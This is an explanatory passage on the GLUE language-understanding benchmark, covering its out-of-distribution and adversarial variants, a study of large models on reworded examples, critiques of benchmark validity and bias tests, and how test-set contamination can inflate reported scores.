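Four of the top five models on GLUE were still in the top five on GLUE-X, and the two sets of scores rose together on most tasks, but not on MRPC. A higher GLUE score was therefore a fair sign that a model would handle ordinary new text better than other models, though it overstated how well the model would do. The AdvGLUE results showed that a high GLUE score was a poor sign of how well a model would handle text designed to fool it.

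GLUE-X also gives some idea of progress on HANS, one of its two test sets for RTE. On the two sets together, the smaller BERT scored 59.5% and T5-large scored 81.5%.

### Large language models on reworded GLUE examples

Researchers can test models that answer in free text on altered GLUE examples without fine-tuning them for each task. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models this way, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and versions of Claude and DeepSeek. Most of the listed models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are for systems well behind the best of late 2026.

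The researchers took examples from MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2 and made three altered versions of each set that were supposed to keep the original labels: paraphrases, small changes such as synonyms or a switch from active to passive voice, and rewrites by a language model prompted to confuse a classifier. They then divided a model's average accuracy on the three altered sets by its accuracy on the original. A model with 90% accuracy on the original and an average of 74% on the altered sets would have a ratio of 0.82.

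Claude's ratio on the four tasks was between 0.79 and 0.82 when it gave its single most probable answer, and between 0.85 and 0.91 when the researchers took the majority of ten randomly varied answers. They argue that testing a model on one fixed answer understates its ability. However, majority votes generally beat single answers, as ensembles did on the GLUE leaderboard, so the comparison is partly between one attempt and ten.

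The ratios probably exaggerate the weakness. Some of the changes, including tense changes and mild shuffling of word order, can alter the correct answer in an inference task. HANS consists largely of pairs in which word order changes the answer. The researchers filtered their rewrites, sometimes using a program instead of a person to judge them. Experience with AdvGLUE suggests that such a filter has to catch many faulty examples.

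### Can a fixed set of tasks measure "general" ability?

Critics object more to GLUE's claim to be general (the G stands for "general") than to any single dataset in it. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that AI researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general systems, although no such benchmark can measure that progress. Their objection concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a good spelling test would lack construct validity if it were used as a test of writing.

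GLUE's makers chose its tasks without first defining general understanding, and they had no agreed list of abilities to borrow. When AL Jallad and colleagues compared diagnostic sets in 2025, they found no standard set of linguistic phenomena and no shared names for them. GLUE sorts its diagnostic examples into four main categories, while the Chinese benchmark CLUE uses nine.

A score of 90 is still informative, even though this argument shows it cannot be read as 90% of language understanding. The nine tasks are a varied sample, so a gain on all of them is some evidence of a gain on other tasks, as the results on GLUE-X confirmed. That evidence is weaker for tasks less similar to the nine.

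Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that evaluation in the field "is broken" but want to repair benchmarks. Bowman helped make GLUE and SuperGLUE, so he has a stake in the question. The paper sets out four requirements, and GLUE falls short on each of them:

- **Design:** a good score should mean that a model can do the task. HANS showed that a model could do well on MNLI while using shortcuts.
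- **Reliable labels:** many labels in CoLA and QQP are open to dispute.
- **Size:** several test sets are too small to detect the gains that researchers typically report.
- **Social bias:** a benchmark should expose harmful bias and give no advantage to biased models. GLUE has no test for it.

SuperGLUE's makers had already tried to address the last point by adding Winogender, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. A model's gender parity score is the share of pairs for which it gives the same answer both times, so a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score, however inaccurate it is. BERT's parity score was 97.8%, but its accuracy was 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

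Bowman and Dahl also reject the popular remedy of collecting examples that current models get wrong. They argue that this guarantees low scores but hides the abilities a benchmark should measure. The objection fits AdvGLUE well, because its makers selected examples by whether three particular models failed on them. It applies less to HANS, whose makers started from a hypothesis about the shortcuts models use and included equal numbers of cases where those shortcuts work and where they fail. Such a test is useful for explaining why models make an error, but poorly suited to estimating how common the error is.

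The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Even if each of the nine tasks met all four of Bowman and Dahl's requirements, the average score would measure performance on only those nine tasks, which is Raji and colleagues' point. But researchers need tests that meet those requirements to find out whether one model is better than another at inference or paraphrase, even if the tests aren't called general.

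### When the test is in the training text

A newer problem, data contamination, affects any GLUE score reported for a large language model. Developers pretrain these models on large amounts of text from the web, where copies of GLUE's datasets have been available for years. If a model has seen a test example with its answer, it can get that example right from memory.

The risk differs from task to task:

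| Task | How test answers could reach the training text |
|---|---|
| SST-2, MRPC, STS-B | the original datasets include them |
| RTE, QNLI | they derive from material published for the RTE contests and SQuAD |
| CoLA | GLUE's labels are private, but the linguistics publications print the sentences with their asterisks |
| MNLI, QQP, WNLI | the answers have never been public |

The development sets are more exposed than the test sets because their answers are public for all nine tasks. Researchers also normally use them when they score a model themselves. Joshi and colleagues must have used them for MNLI and QQP unless they used the GLUE server, because only the server can score the test sets.

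A simple calculation shows the possible effect. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the examples and has an accuracy of *a* on the rest, its measured accuracy is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

A model that has memorised 30% of a test and gets 80% of the other examples right will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86%. That is six points too high, about the gap between BERT and people on GLUE. Seeing a sentence without its label matters much less, although it may make the sentence easier to process.

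Outsiders can rarely measure *m* because they would need to search the training text. Yang and colleagues note that developers of large models such as ChatGPT had not disclosed that text, so there is no clear way to decide what counts as unfamiliar to these models. The same problem affects GLUE-X, because its IMDB and Amazon reviews come from public websites and a web-trained model may have read them.

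Rewording the examples, as Joshi and colleagues did, is a partial check for memorisation. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on a paraphrase, but so should a model that is merely sensitive to phrasing, so a lower score could have either cause. New examples written after a model's training text was collected are a cleaner test, but GLUE's test sets have not changed since 2019.

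Contamination does less harm when researchers compare two ways of fine-tuning the same pretrained model. Both versions start with the same memorised examples, so the difference between their scores can still show which method works better, even if both scores are too high.
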